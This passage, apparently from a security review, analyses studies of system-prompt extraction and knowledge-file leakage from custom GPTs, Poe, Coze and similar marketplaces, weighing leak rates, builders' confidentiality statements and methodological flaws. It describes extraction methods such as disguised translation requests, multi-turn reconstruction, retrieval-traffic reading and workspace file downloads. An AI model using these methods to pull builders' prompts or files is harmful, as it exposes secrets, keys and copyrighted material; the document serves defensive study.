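Plain requests were also better suited to custom GPTs than to Poe's applications. OpenAI gave all GPTs the same preamble, so one request could be written to fit every GPT. Poe's applications ran on models from several companies and had no shared opening text to exploit.

The GPT survey better shows how exposed an ordinary builder was in early 2024, because its sample was large and its main request needed no skill. The comparison within the Poe test is more useful for judging defences. A defensive statement that stops the handwritten requests in circulation may do little against a query tuned by a program, so a platform that tests its protection only with handwritten requests will overestimate it.

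### Coze and other marketplaces

For two years, almost all the large counts of leaked instructions came from custom GPTs. In June 2026, *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reported tests of 200 applications on each of six platforms: the GPT Store, Poe, ByteDance's Coze, Alibaba's Tongyi Agent Platform, Baidu's AgentBuilder and Tencent's Yuanqi. The team chose applications from different categories and levels of popularity.

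The researchers took their requests from public collections and sent each one ten times. They accepted a leak if the builder confirmed it. If they could not reach the builder, they required at least seven of the ten replies to agree in content and two researchers to judge independently that the text was the prompt. This rule is strict, because a real attacker needs to get the prompt only once.

Even so, 1,064 of the 1,200 applications (88.7%) leaked, with rates ranging from 81.0% to 93.5% across the platforms. Yang and colleagues label the platforms A to F, so readers can't tell which rate is Coze's, but at least 81% of the applications sampled on Poe leaked. The researchers describe the prompts they targeted as hidden, which makes this better evidence about Poe's confidential setting than the earlier test of 50 public prompts. However, they don't report how many of the Poe builders had turned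 that setting on.

FlowGPT, another marketplace, is not among the six, and no published study appears to report how often applications there revealed their instructions. Shen and colleagues tested it only for leaks of knowledge files and found none, though on Poe they obtained files by asking for them in the chat.

About 52% of the leaking applications, or some 553, contained a defensive statement telling the model to keep quiet. Yang and colleagues conclude that such statements offer limited protection. They don't say how many of the 136 applications that held out also had one. Even if all 136 did, 553 of 689 defended applications leaked, so the leak rate among defended applications was at least 80% when requests of this kind were repeated ten times.

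Of the leaked prompts, 2.9% contained personal details such as names or home addresses, and 1.6%, from about 17 applications, contained keys or other access secrets. The builder of a popular travel planner had put the key for a mapping service in the prompt, and cancelled it after the researchers got in touch. The earlier GPT survey recommended keeping data behind an outside service, but this does not protect the data if the key to the service is in the instructions.

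Yang and colleagues then tested a defense that a platform could add but a builder couldn't. They used three small open models and had another model score each reply from 1 to 10 for how much of the prompt it revealed. With only a defensive statement, the average scores were between 4.7 and 6.1. Extractions tended to succeed when the model gave the statement little weight compared with the user's request, starting from the first token of the reply. The researchers therefore placed a short run of trained numbers after the statement. These numbers don't correspond to any words, but they direct the model's attention back to the statement. The average scores fell to between 1.4 and 2.1, and the quality of ordinary answers dropped by less than one point out of ten.

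A builder typing into a form can't add such numbers, so the platform would have to do it, which would take about nine minutes of computing per prompt on one high-end chip. The protection also weakened over repeated rounds of attack. The researchers selected the attacker's best requests by comparing the replies with the true prompt, which no real attacker could do. After 90 rounds, the replies had come much closer to the prompt in meaning, though most of what leaked by then was paraphrase.

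## The test of 10,000 custom GPTs in 2024

The February 2024 survey sent each custom GPT at most three requests and obtained the instructions of about 90%. Later that year, Wei and colleagues tested 10,000 GPTs much more persistently. They made up to ten attempts with open requests and up to ten with disguised ones, then worked on the remaining GPTs by hand. They also searched the extracted instructions for defensive statements, so their results show how often GPTs with such statements leaked. They compiled their list in June 2024, ran tests from July to October and published the study in June 2025.

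### The sample and the three phases

The list of 100,000 GPTs came from GPTStore.ai, the unofficial directory that the February survey had used. That survey took the 10,000 most popular GPTs. Wei and colleagues drew theirs at random from three usage groups, so they also tested GPTs that hardly anyone used. They describe the sample as balanced but don't report how many GPTs came from each group or how often each group leaked. If they drew similar numbers from each group, heavily used GPTs probably made up a larger share of the sample than of the directory, and the overall leak rate may differ from the directory's.

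An automated browser opened each GPT's page, typed a request into the chat and saved the reply. The first phase used open requests for the exact wording of the instructions, because models tended to paraphrase them. The second phase used requests disguised as other tasks, such as proofreading or translation. In both phases, the browser sent requests until a reply passed the success test or ten attempts had failed.

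In the third phase, the researchers asked the GPT over several turns what it did and how it worked, and then had it write instructions for a similar application. They did not ask for its own instructions.

### How many GPTs leaked

Open requests were enough for more than nine GPTs in ten:

| Requests | GPTs tried | Newly extracted | Success rate in this round | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
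| Open | 10,000 | 9,515 | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| Disguised, sent automatically | 485 | 161 | 33.2% | 96.8% |
| Disguised, refined by hand | 324 | 217 | 67.0% | 98.9% |

The paper gives the total as 98.8%, but 9,515, 161 and 217 add up to 9,893, or 98.9%. The researchers seem to have rounded 95.15% down to 95.1% and 3.78% down to 3.7% before adding them.

With a sample this large, chance differences in which GPTs were picked hardly affect the figure. The 95% Wilson interval for 9,893 out of 10,000 runs from 98.7% to 99.1%. Any serious doubt about the figure would be about what the researchers counted as a leak.

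The total is higher than February's 90%, but Wei and colleagues made more attempts, used more kinds of request and judged success differently, so the increase doesn't show that GPTs had become easier to extract from.

The hand-refined requests did better than the automatic ones, even though they were used on GPTs that had already refused everything else. A person could read a refusal and adapt the next request, and some GPTs that refused a direct request complied after a longer conversation. The paper states no limit on attempts for this part, so the 67% is best read as what a determined person could achieve.

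That left 107 GPTs for the third phase, which produced acceptable instructions for 54 of them and nothing usable for the other 53. The 54 are not leaks in the same sense, because the GPTs wrote new text on request. The researchers accepted the text if a shadow copy built from it answered much like the original, so a good description of a GPT's behaviour could pass without containing a sentence of the builder's wording.

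A smaller collection from the same year also suggests that patient manual work nearly always recovered a GPT's instructions. In *Raccoon*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) chose 200 GPTs at random from more than 48,000 and collected the instructions of 197 by hand. The other three had expired links or were duplicates.

### GPTs with and without a defensive statement

To find the defensive statements, Wei and colleagues had a small open model, Llama 3 8B, read the instructions and pick out any passage meant to protect them. They counted 2,157 GPTs with such a statement, just over a fifth of the sample. The paper reports how those GPTs fared, and the figures for the rest follow by subtraction:

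| Outcome | With a statement | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked to an open request | 1,672 (77.5%) | 7,843 (100%) |
| Leaked to an automatic disguised request | 161 (7.5%) | 0 |
| Leaked to a hand-refined request | 217 (10.1%) | 0 |
| Reconstructed only | 54 (2.5%) | 0 |
| Nothing usable obtained | 53 (2.5%) | 0 |
| All GPTs | 2,157 | 7,843 |

Of the 10,000 GPTs tested, 2,157 had a defensive statement and 7,843 did not. Open requests succeeded on 9,515 GPTs, including 1,672 with a defensive statement. The remaining 7,843 successes match the number of GPTs without one, so by the study's figures, every GPT without a defensive statement revealed its instructions within ten attempts, despite OpenAI's general safeguards. Nearly all the resistance in the sample came from statements that builders had written themselves.

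Those sentences delayed extraction more often than they prevented it. About 95% of the GPTs with such sentences had leaked by the end of the hand-refined requests. Figures from the 2026 test of six platforms by Yang and colleagues similarly imply a leak rate of at least 80% among defended applications.

The two columns split cleanly partly because of how the researchers classified the GPTs. All 485 GPTs that resisted open requests are among the 2,157 counted as having defensive statements, including the 107 that never recited their instructions. The researchers did not obtain those instructions, so they must have inferred from the refusals that at least some of these GPTs had defensive statements. Wu and colleagues did this explicitly in 2025, when they called any GPT that withstood their basic request "protected".

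A refusal doesn't prove that a GPT has a defensive statement, but the main conclusion holds even if none of the 107 GPTs had one. Defended GPTs would still have resisted open requests about 14 times as often as undefended ones, with 378 of 2,050 resisting (18.4%) compared with 107 of 7,950 (1.3%).

An error in the other direction is also likely. Some of the 161 GPTs that leaked to automatic disguised requests left out the defensive passage when they recited their instructions. If some of the 7,843 did the same, the count missed their defensive passages, and open requests defeated more than 77.5% of defended GPTs. For example, if one in twenty of the 7,843 left out a defensive passage, the true figure would be about 81%.

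The 77.5% also depends on the ten attempts. A statement that stopped an open request 80% of the time, independently each time, would stop all ten only 10.7% of the time (0.8¹⁰). The study doesn't report how many attempts each GPT withstood. A statement counted as a failure may still have turned away most people who were just curious and asked once.

### What set the stronger statements apart

Wei and colleagues divided the statements into weak, moderate and strong according to which requests eventually succeeded:

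| Label | GPTs | What got the instructions | Typical contents of the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1,672 | Open requests | An order not to reveal the instructions |
| Moderate | 161 | Automatic disguised requests | The order, examples of requests to refuse, and a set reply |
| Strong | 217 | Hand-refined requests | The same, often with signs of hostile intent to look for and a set reply to anything off topic |

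The 77.5% figure covers all 2,157 GPTs with any confidentiality statement, although the paper's summary of these results applies it to those with "only simple confidentiality statements".

Builders can't use the table to estimate how likely a particular kind of statement is to work, because the researchers assigned the labels after the tests. That estimate would require knowing how many of the detailed statements failed against open requests. Suppose that 600 statements listed examples of forbidden requests and 300 of those failed immediately. The other 300 would make up most of the 378 moderate and strong statements, so listing examples would seem to be an effective defence even though half of the statements that did so had failed.

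The researchers found that some GPTs with detailed statements still gave up their instructions in response to a request the builder had specifically listed as forbidden. They suggest that randomness in a model's choice of words may be responsible, and recommend a filter that checks each request before it reaches the model.

Such a filter would have to recognise extraction requests, which is difficult. Yang and colleagues tried an existing detector of hostile requests on their extraction requests, and it caught only 38.3% of them. The detector checks for attempts to replace the application's task with another one, which many extraction requests don't involve.

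GPTs with stronger defences also had longer defensive passages, although their instructions as a whole were about the same length. Wei and colleagues conclude that longer defensive statements generally protect better. But the longer statements also contained examples, set replies and rules about off-topic questions, any of which could explain the better protection. Builders who write long defences may also be more likely to test them and fix the gaps.

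A longer defensive statement could conceivably work better just because it has more tokens competing for attention. A model converts each earlier token's score into a share of attention with an exponential function, which magnifies small differences. In the successful extractions that Yang and colleagues examined, the tokens of the user's request scored only slightly higher than those of the defensive statement but received much more of the attention. Wei and colleagues did not test the effect of length by padding a short statement with neutral text and checking whether it resisted extraction better.

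Liang and colleagues came closest when they placed a long, meaningless, repeated string in front of prompts on Llama-2 7B, a small open model. The rate of complete copies fell from 37% to 6%. A single sentence forbidding disclosure reduced it only to 29%, a change smaller than the reported spread of 16 percentage points. The model mostly recited the string instead of the prompt, so the string acted as a decoy and the result is weak evidence about length. The string also failed to hold up against the newer mix of requests that Yang and colleagues used, where three small models still had an average leak score of about 5.7 on a scale from 1 to 10.

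### Experiments that added a statement to the same instructions

A marketplace survey compares different GPTs by different builders. An experiment can add a statement to a fixed set of instructions and measure the change, which is better evidence that the statement caused it. Wang and colleagues did this with their 197 sets of GPT instructions. They collected 14 defensive texts from Twitter, GitHub and the GPTs themselves, and tested seven models with 42 requests. A request succeeded if the reply contained more than 80% of the true instructions in the right order. The table shows, for five of the models, the success rate of the best single request, averaged over the 14 texts where a statement was present:

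| Model | No statement | With a statement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-1106 | 99% | 3% |
| GPT-3.5-1106 | 84% | 26% |
| Gemini Pro | 95% | 60% |
| Llama-2 70B | 95% | 90% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 94% | 92% |

The same statements almost eliminated leaks on one model but had almost no effect on two others. Wang and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trained its 1106 versions more thoroughly to follow safety instructions. If so, the model's training limits how well a builder's wording can work, and builders of custom GPTs have no influence over that training.

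The 3% for GPT-4-1106 is hard to reconcile with the 77.5% of defended marketplace GPTs that leaked to open requests. Part of the gap comes from how leaks were counted. Wang and colleagues report the success rate of one request, sent once to each application, while Wei and colleagues counted a leak if any of up to ten attempts worked. Wei and colleagues also ran their tests on OpenAI's live service in the second half of 2024, perhaps with other models. And builders' own defensive statements may have been worse than the 14 that Wang and colleagues selected as representative. Neither study shows how much each difference contributed.

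In the same experiment, the longest defensive texts protected best. Wang and colleagues grouped the texts as short, medium and long, but they describe the groups as differing in both length and complexity, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length either.

Zheng and colleagues ran a similar comparison on four newer models in 2026. They scored how closely the extracted text matched the real prompt in meaning, with 1 as identical. The average score was 0.719 without protection, 0.676 with a plain order not to reveal the prompt, and 0.587 with a detailed defence that described many kinds of extraction request. On Claude Opus 4.5, the score was slightly higher with the plain order than with no defence (0.616 against 0.600). As in the marketplace results, a plain order was a poor defence, and a detailed one did better but was still far from reliable.

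### What the researchers accepted as a leak

Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they had no ground truth to check the replies against. In the first two phases, they accepted a reply if it contained the opening sentence of OpenAI's standard preamble. Some of their requests gave the GPT the first few words of that sentence and told it to start there.

This makes the test easier to pass than readers of the headline figure might expect. A model could pass by completing the sentence and then stopping, or by continuing with a summary or made-up text. A good decoy, like the ones 14 popular GPTs were using in April 2024, might also pass.

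The test can also miss real leaks. It wouldn't count a reply that recited everything the GPT's builder had written but left out OpenAI's preamble. One of the disguised requests asked the GPT to translate its instructions into another language, and the test would miss those leaks too unless the researchers translated the replies back before checking them, which the paper doesn't mention. The low success rate of the automatic disguised requests may therefore be partly due to leaks the test missed.

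A tester who controls the prompt can avoid both problems. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers put a random 16-character string in each model's system prompt and told the model to protect it. About eight in ten models disclosed the string. Even if the string had contained only digits, a model would have had a one in 10¹⁶ chance of guessing it, so a correct answer shows that the model copied at least that part of the prompt. Wei and colleagues had to rely on repetition because they couldn't plant a secret in other people's GPTs.

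### What agreement between extractions can prove

The researchers picked 500 GPTs at random from the 9,515 and extracted each one's instructions three times with three different requests. They compared the results on four measures of similarity. About 80% of the instructions scored above 0.9 for shared vocabulary, shared word order and closeness in meaning. The fourth measure is based on whether one text contains the whole of the other, so a single changed letter can reduce the score to zero.

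The researchers then read the extractions with lower scores. Most mismatches had harmless causes. Some replies included OpenAI's instructions for the built-in tools along with the builder's text, and others differed from that text by a few characters, such as a missing plural.

The open requests succeeded on about 7,660 of the 10,000 GPTs, or 77%, if only GPTs with consistent extractions count as successes. This standard is probably too strict, given what the manual reading found, but it gives a rough lower figure for readers who don't trust the opening-sentence test.

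Agreement was weaker among the GPTs that had needed a disguised request. Of the 161 that leaked in response to automatic disguised requests, 148 scored above 0.9 for similarity in meaning, but only 114 did for shared vocabulary and 111 for shared word order. Some differences arose because these GPTs left out their defensive passages. For the 217 hand-refined extractions, the researchers relied on shadow copies instead.

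Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito introduced the idea of treating agreement as evidence and tested it on known prompts with a specially trained program. Wei and colleagues adopted the idea without the program, and nobody has checked their threshold of 0.9 against known GPT instructions.

When the instructions are long, high agreement is good evidence that the GPT didn't make them up, because several hundred words about a particular task are very unlikely to come out nearly the same three times by chance. The evidence is much weaker for short instructions, and Wei and colleagues noticed that many builders had written only a few characters. If OpenAI's preamble ran to 80 words and the builder's text to 8, two extractions that agreed only on the preamble would still share 80 of 88 words, or 91%, and pass the threshold. The paper doesn't mention removing the preamble before comparing. But a builder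 who wrote only eight words has little to lose if they leak.

Repeated extractions can also all leave out the same text. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito extracted the system prompt of Claude 3 Sonnet through several languages in March 2024 and got the same text each time. It lacked three sentences that were in the version Anthropic had made public and contained one that was not. The researchers thought Anthropic had probably changed the prompt in the days between. That is plausible, but the result would have been the same if the model had consistently left out those sentences.

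A model can be consistently wrong. Zheng and colleagues found that 11 of 41 models named the wrong company as their developer, and six of those never gave the right answer in repeated attempts with different requests. The likely cause is the models' training text, which would affect every attempt in the same way. In a separate test with known prompts, the researchers found a correlation of 0.94 between agreement and accuracy. They still caution that for models whose prompts they did not know, their score measures agreement, not accuracy.

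A similarity above 0.9 also doesn't guarantee that two texts contain the same instructions. The reversed calendar instruction from Li and colleagues scored 96.7 out of 100 even on BERTScore, a measure meant to reflect meaning, while the faithful rewording scored 86.5. A model repeating its instructions is unlikely to reverse them by accident. But if it dropped a "not" from a long prompt, the scores would barely change, and the error would matter to someone copying the application.

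Even with an official text for comparison, it may not be possible to tell whether an extraction is complete. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) compares five leaked Claude prompts with the versions Anthropic published. For Fable 5 and Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, the leaked files contained between 76% and 94% of the official text's five-word sequences but were five to seven times as long as the official text. The overlap confirms that much of the leaked text is genuine, but it can't show whether the rest came from unpublished instructions or somewhere else.

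## How uploaded files leaked, 2023 to 2025

In most large tests, researchers obtained the instructions of about 90% of applications or more, but published success rates for knowledge files range from 0% to 100%. Much of this spread comes from researchers measuring different things, from whether a file's name appeared in the chat to whether the original document could be downloaded, since the GPTs can't have differed that much. Some of the percentages also include GPTs that may have had no files to leak.

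### A success rate of 41.2%

For *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024), Su, Zhao and colleagues sent automated requests to 1,000 GPTs in the first half of 2024. They obtained instructions from 920 of them and recorded 412 cases of file leakage, which they report as a success rate of 41.2%.

The leak rate would be 41.2% only if all 1,000 GPTs had files, and Su and colleagues don't say how many did. They favoured GPTs that could run code, analyse data and handle files, so the share with files was probably higher than usual. Shen and colleagues found files in 23.8% of GPTs across the GPT Store. At that rate, 1,000 GPTs picked at random would include about 238 with files, far fewer than the 412 that supposedly leaked them. If all 412 leaks were real, the leak rate among GPTs with files was between 41.2% and 100%, the upper limit applying if only those 412 had files. If 500 had files, for example,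 the rate was 82.4%.

It is also unclear what counted as a leak. The researchers write only that they analysed the replies systematically, and their printed example is a reply that lists a file with a link. A link is weak evidence that a file's contents leaked, because in the February 2024 survey of popular GPTs, 88% of those with files gave file names and links, but only 12.7% gave any contents.

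Su and colleagues noticed that the GPTs that resisted shared a Code Interpreter setting that stopped users from running code. They describe it as an option that the builder had "set", but they presumably mean that the tool was off, since code can run only when it is on. Some of these GPTs may have had no files to leak.

### Five routes out of a custom GPT

A July 2025 study by Shen and colleagues explains much of the disagreement. Earlier researchers had mostly tested what a GPT would reveal in conversation. Shen's team also examined the GPT as a web application, where data about files can leak as it passes between OpenAI's servers and the user's browser.

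The headline figure of 651,022 GPTs applies only to the store records, which the team collected on 17 July 2024 by searching the GPT Store for each of the 10,000 most common English words. Of these GPTs, 154,870 had knowledge files, about four each on average. The most common types were PDFs (406,411), Word documents (56,245) and plain text files (55,040).

Other tests used much smaller samples, because OpenAI allowed each account only 40 prompts every three hours. The researchers recorded the network traffic from conversations with 1,466 GPTs, drawn from the 1,000 most used and 500 random ones. They tested downloads on 450 GPTs with files. In all, they found five routes by which information about files could leak:

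| Route | What an outsider could get | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| Store records | The files' IDs and types, and how many there were | The web service |
| Start-up messages | The same details, plus titles and sizes | The web service |
| Retrieval messages | IDs, titles and the text of many files | The web service |
| Code workspace | The original files | The web service and the model |
| Chat requests | Titles and contents, sometimes incomplete or invented | The model |

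One way to separate faults in the web service from failures of the model is to ask whether the leak would still have happened if the model had refused every request. The store records and start-up messages would still have leaked, because OpenAI's servers sent them without waiting for the model to reply. Refusing would have prevented a leak in the chat. Shen and colleagues use a different classification, in which chat requests and downloads both count as broken access control, meaning that a system fails to restrict people to the data they are entitled to see.

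### What the servers sent to every visitor

Anyone who searched the store received file IDs, types and counts in the data behind the results page. Security specialists call this excessive data exposure, which means that a server sends more data than the page needs and relies on the page not to display it.

At the start of each conversation, another message gave the browser the titles and sizes of the GPT's files. Yu and colleagues had told OpenAI in 2023 that its programming interface was revealing file names and sizes, and OpenAI had then restricted the queries that returned them. But Shen and colleagues print a start-up message, timestamped December 2024, that still contains both.

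The most serious leak in the traffic came from the built-in tool that searches the knowledge files. Its results went to the user's browser as well as to the model, and they often contained a file's full text. This exposed 55.3% of the knowledge files in the GPTs tested, including 320 of 360 Word documents (88.9%) and 1,752 of 3,404 PDFs (51.5%). The leak did not affect images or videos.

Size largely determined which files leaked. In the GPTs that Shen and colleagues examined, the exposed files were always the smallest, up to a combined total of about 100,000 tokens. The average single file was larger than that, at about 118,000 tokens. Shen and colleagues think that OpenAI prepared files for searching in order of size. Another possibility is that OpenAI gave the model small files whole instead of selecting passages from them, as the command label "context_stuff" in one of the printed messages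 suggests.

The researchers saw no difference in the start-up or retrieval messages whether they asked for a list of files or sent only a space, so no clever request was needed. A defensive statement can change the model's reply, but it can't remove a file's text from a message the server has already sent.

Yan, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Detecting File Knowledge Leakage in GPT App Ecosystem*, found the same kind of leak in a separate sample. They took 1,000 popular GPTs from each of eight categories and identified 1,331 with files. They found the contents of 3,645 files from 618 of these GPTs in network traffic. The files included a bank's internal audit records. They report that 46.4% of the 1,331 leaked, but 189 of those were inaccessible or didn't respond properly. The rate was 54.1% among the 1,142 they tested.

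Yan and colleagues checked 20 of the leaking GPTs by hand and found one that listed ten files in the chat but exposed only five in its traffic. The size limit that Shen and colleagues observed would explain the difference.

Yan's team also reports that writing GPTs were the safest. Only 4 of 130 (3.1%) leaked files through the traffic, compared with 32% to 59% in the other categories. Many of the 165 inaccessible GPTs may have been in the writing category, which would make it look safe because the researchers had tested so little of it. This is only a guess, since the paper doesn't break the inaccessible GPTs down by category. The builders of writing GPTs are unlikely to have found such an effective defence, because the leak came from OpenAI's servers.

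### Downloading the original files

OpenAI restricted access to the knowledge files in Code Interpreter's workspace. The builder could download a file through its link, while any other user got an error message. However, this permission check did not cover copies of the files.

Shen and colleagues tested 296 GPTs with Code Interpreter, and 284 (95.95%) leaked original files. The researchers downloaded 1,177 of the 1,266 files in these GPTs, but none of the 587 files in the 154 GPTs without the tool.

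Shen and colleagues also attribute the failed downloads in the February 2024 survey to the permission check. The survey's 12.7% is therefore a better measure of how often OpenAI's check blocked a plain request than of how well GPTs protected their files.

A leak required the model to comply with the request and the server to release a file that the user had no right to. Of the 12 GPTs that resisted, six had a technical error that stopped all downloads, even of files that users had supplied themselves. The other six refused because of defensive statements. Without the six that could not deliver any file, the success rate rises to 284 of 290, or 97.9%.

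The refusals protected only the original files. The researchers could still use the search tool to read text from the six defended GPTs' files, and that text included instructions never to reveal the files.

No files were downloaded from the 154 GPTs without Code Interpreter, because these GPTs have no workspace from which to serve a file. Even without that explanation, the result would be strong evidence that such downloads are rare, with a 95% Wilson interval from 0% to 2.4%.

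### The estimate of 79,800 GPTs at risk

The store records contained 83,208 GPTs with both knowledge files and Code Interpreter. Shen and colleagues multiplied that number by the success rate:

83,208 × 95.95% ≈ 79,800

Outsiders could have downloaded an estimated 388,656 files from custom GPTs, but nobody knows how many outsiders did so.

The 95% interval for the success rate runs from 93.0% to 97.7%, which gives a range of about 77,400 to 81,300 GPTs. That range assumes the tested GPTs were a random sample of those with files, and they probably weren't. Code Interpreter was on in 66% of the 450 tested but only 54% of all GPTs with files. Random selection would produce a gap that large less than once in a million samples. The estimate is still reasonable, because the fault was on OpenAI's servers and there is little reason to think it affected the untested GPTs much less. The main uncertainty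 is how many of them had defensive statements that worked.

Su and colleagues had found another weakness in the workspace a year earlier. GPTs that a user had open during the same period shared a workspace, so a well-defended GPT's files could leak through a badly defended one. A builder could not prevent this by changing the GPT's instructions. Shen and colleagues don't report whether the weakness still existed when they ran their tests.

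Builders also had trouble finding out what strangers could see. OpenAI let builders download their own files, so a builder who tested a GPT from the account that created it could get a file that other users couldn't. One builder who had tested only from the creating account asked about this on OpenAI's community forum, in *Is it expected that users can open Knowledge Base JSON files*. Another reported, in *Chat-only users can open/copy Custom GPT Knowledge files in the file panel*, that people who had bought access to a GPT could open its files in a side panel. If this unconfirmed report is right, those users could get the files without asking the model for them.

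### Text in the chat

Yu and colleagues tested 10 GPTs without Code Interpreter in 2023 and obtained files from all of them, while Shen and colleagues obtained none from 154 such GPTs. The results are compatible because Yu's team accepted text from a file that the GPT displayed in the chat, whereas Shen's team counted only downloads of the original. A GPT that can't provide a file for download can still quote from it. The two studies largely agree on GPTs with Code Interpreter, and Yu's team obtained files from all 14 that they tested.

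Custom GPTs can leak a lot of text from their uploaded files just by quoting them. In *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested 25 GPTs in fields such as law, finance and medicine. Without using Code Interpreter, they got the GPTs to repeat the passages their search tool had found. All 25 leaked file text, 17 on the first request and eight on the second, and a request yielded about 750 words on average.

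The researchers then tried to reconstruct whole documents. From a GPT built on the Harry Potter novels, 100 requests recovered 41.7% of the first book, or about 32,000 of its 77,000 words. From a GPT of their own that held 1,569,000 words of recent Wikipedia articles, 100 requests recovered 3.2%, or roughly 50,000 words. The number of requests limited how much text came out, so the larger collection lost a smaller share of its contents even though it was no better protected.

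Qi and colleagues also assumed the attacker knew more about the novel. They asked that GPT for questions covering every chapter and used them to direct the searches. For the Wikipedia collection, they assumed no knowledge of the contents and asked for questions on any topic the GPT had information about. Models may also have memorized parts of a famous novel in training, which makes copying it easier. The Wikipedia articles were too recent for that to be likely, so the result for them better indicates how easily a builder's private documents could be copied.

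Wu and colleagues also report getting details of all 24 knowledge files they asked about. The files belonged to five top-ranked GPTs, and 17 of them to one programming assistant, Grimoire. Files in the same GPT share the same instructions, so this is closer to five tests than to 24. They judged success by the chat replies and didn't check whether they could download the original files.

They identified GPTs with files by looking for mentions of files in the extracted instructions, so they may have missed some. That could help explain why they found files in only about 5% of top GPTs, when the February 2024 survey found them in 34% of popular ones.

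Yan's team tested chat replies as well as traffic. Requests in ordinary language exposed files in 813 GPTs (71.2% of those the team could test), and requests written as computer commands exposed files in 885 (77.5%). A program sorted the replies by looking for refusals and for denials that any files existed, so it could have counted a GPT that invented a list of files as leaking them.

With the different tests side by side, much of the disagreement disappears:

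| Study | What counted as a leak | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, Code Interpreter off | File text in the chat | 10 of 10 GPTs |
| Qi and colleagues | File text in the chat | 25 of 25 GPTs |
| Wu and colleagues | Details of files in the chat | 24 of 24 files, from 5 GPTs |
| Yan and colleagues, chat | A reply that appeared to reveal files | 885 of 1,142 GPTs |
| Yan and colleagues, traffic | File contents in network messages | 618 of 1,142 GPTs |
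| Su and colleagues | A reply judged to expose files | 412 of 1,000 GPTs, an unknown number of them without files |
| Shen and colleagues, Code Interpreter on | Download of an original file | 284 of 296 GPTs |
| Shen and colleagues, Code Interpreter off | Download of an original file | 0 of 154 GPTs |

### Checking file names against the real ones

Shen and colleagues took the true file names from the start-up and retrieval messages, which paired file IDs with titles. The names that GPTs gave in the chat had an accuracy of 0.842 with Code Interpreter (4,515 files) and 0.654 without it (2,005 files).

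In both groups, accuracy equals the reported recall, the share of real files that a GPT named correctly. So GPTs with the tool apparently named about 84% of their files, and those without it about 65%. The tool probably helps because the model can look up the workspace's contents instead of relying on whatever file information is in its input.

Counts of leaking GPTs will be too high if they include GPTs that made up a file list, and counts of exposed files will be too low if GPTs listed only some of their files. The check covered only file names, so it doesn't show how accurately GPTs quoted the files' contents.

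### Whose files they were

Many of the leaked documents did not belong to the builder. Two researchers on Shen's team read 566 of the downloaded PDFs and classed 163 (28.8%) as infringing copyright, 365 as legitimate or potentially so, and 38 as unknown. They agreed on 94.7% of the files before discussing the rest. The 163 included books from Springer, Elsevier and O'Reilly, training materials for certification exams that cost more than $2,000, and internal documents from a listed company worth about $400 million.

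Of the leaked PDFs the researchers reviewed, 28.8% carried an explicit notice forbidding reproduction, which the researchers took as a sign that the builder had uploaded the work without permission. Those PDFs made up fewer than half of the 1,177 files they downloaded. The paper's summary gives 28.8% as the share of leaked files that "are copyrighted", but copyright automatically covers most written work, including the builder's own.

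Shen and colleagues describe their count as an approximate lower bound on infringement. It could be too low, because they classed research papers and lecture slides as potentially legitimate, and publishers or lecturers may hold the rights to those. It could also be too high, because a notice claiming the rights to a book doesn't show that the builder lacked permission to use it. For example, a training company that uploaded its own course materials would have counted as an infringer.

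Who a leak harms depends on who owns the material. If the training company's own materials leak, the company loses control of something it sells. If the file is a pirated textbook, the leak harms the publisher, but the builder had already made the book's contents available to every user of the GPT.

### Defensive statements for files

Six GPTs had refused downloads, which suggested that defensive statements could protect files. To test this, Shen and colleagues added each of three defensive statements they had found in that part of the study to three ordinary sets of instructions, such as instructions to act as Socrates. They also built three GPTs with only a defensive statement. Each of the 12 GPTs held four test files, which the researchers tried to download.

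The longest statement, a formal set of confidentiality rules, protected all four files when used alone, but every file leaked in the three GPTs that also had other instructions. Another statement, an instruction to reply with a set refusal, protected the files in one GPT that had other instructions, but every file leaked in the other three GPTs. With the shortest statement, an explicit ban on downloading and copying, only one of 16 files leaked.

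Shen and colleagues conclude that clear, explicit orders work better. That is plausible, but the shortest statement also told the GPT to answer only questions about Magento, a program for running online shops. A request for a file is off topic for such a GPT, so the topic limit may explain some or all of the result. The limit would also have made the GPT useless for its intended role as Socrates. A fair test would have left it out.

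The experiment is also very small. Each combination was a single GPT whose four files shared the same instructions, so complying once could expose them all. With no repeated trials reported, chance may explain some of the odd reversals. Still, the results give builders good reason not to assume that a statement copied from a GPT that seems secure will work in their own. In the earlier trial by Yu and colleagues, all four experts extracted a file despite a statement written to protect it.

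Instructions not to repeat file text also did little in Qi's laboratory test. With no defence, requests to Llama 3 8B, a small open model, recovered 88.9% of the text by the researchers' measure. Telling the model not to repeat anything from the retrieved text lowered this only to 87.6%. Changing how the model processed the order of its input lowered it to 58.0%, and using both defences lowered it to 52.3%. Builders of custom GPTs can add the instruction, but only OpenAI could change how the model processes its input.

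Builders could reliably stop downloads of the original files by switching off Code Interpreter. To keep text from leaking through retrieval messages, Shen and colleagues suggest uploading about 100,000 tokens of random filler in small files, to use up the limit before the real documents are reached. They expect the GPT to work as well as before, but report no test of this. If the limit also determines what the model can read, the filler could hide the documents from the GPT itself. It also might not stop requests like Qi's, which search for particular passages.

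### Poe and FlowGPT

Shen and colleagues built their own applications on Poe and FlowGPT with the same four test files, so they knew exactly what each application contained. Their results don't measure how often other builders' files leaked on those platforms.

On Poe, the researchers found only one way to get the files, which was through the chat. When they asked an application to list its files, it summarised them, and a button below the reply opened a panel with the files' titles and contents. Poe had put that button there for users. Showing sources lets users check an answer, but it also means that a builder can't count on the documents staying private. The leak came more from a product decision than from a failure of the model, and it isn't clear that a defensive statement would have prevented it.

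The researchers got no file data from FlowGPT, where they tested only the general-purpose applications because the role-play characters don't accept knowledge files. They found none in the store records or network messages, even though FlowGPT moves data in much the same way as OpenAI's store, and the application refused every request in the chat. The paper doesn't say how many applications or requests this involved. The network result is more informative than the refusals, because it shows that a platform can let an application use files without sending their names and text to every visitor's browser.

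## Copying applications from their extracted instructions

Anyone who extracts a custom GPT's instructions can paste them into a new GPT and publish it. How much this hurts the original builder depends on how closely the copy behaves like the original and whether it attracts users.

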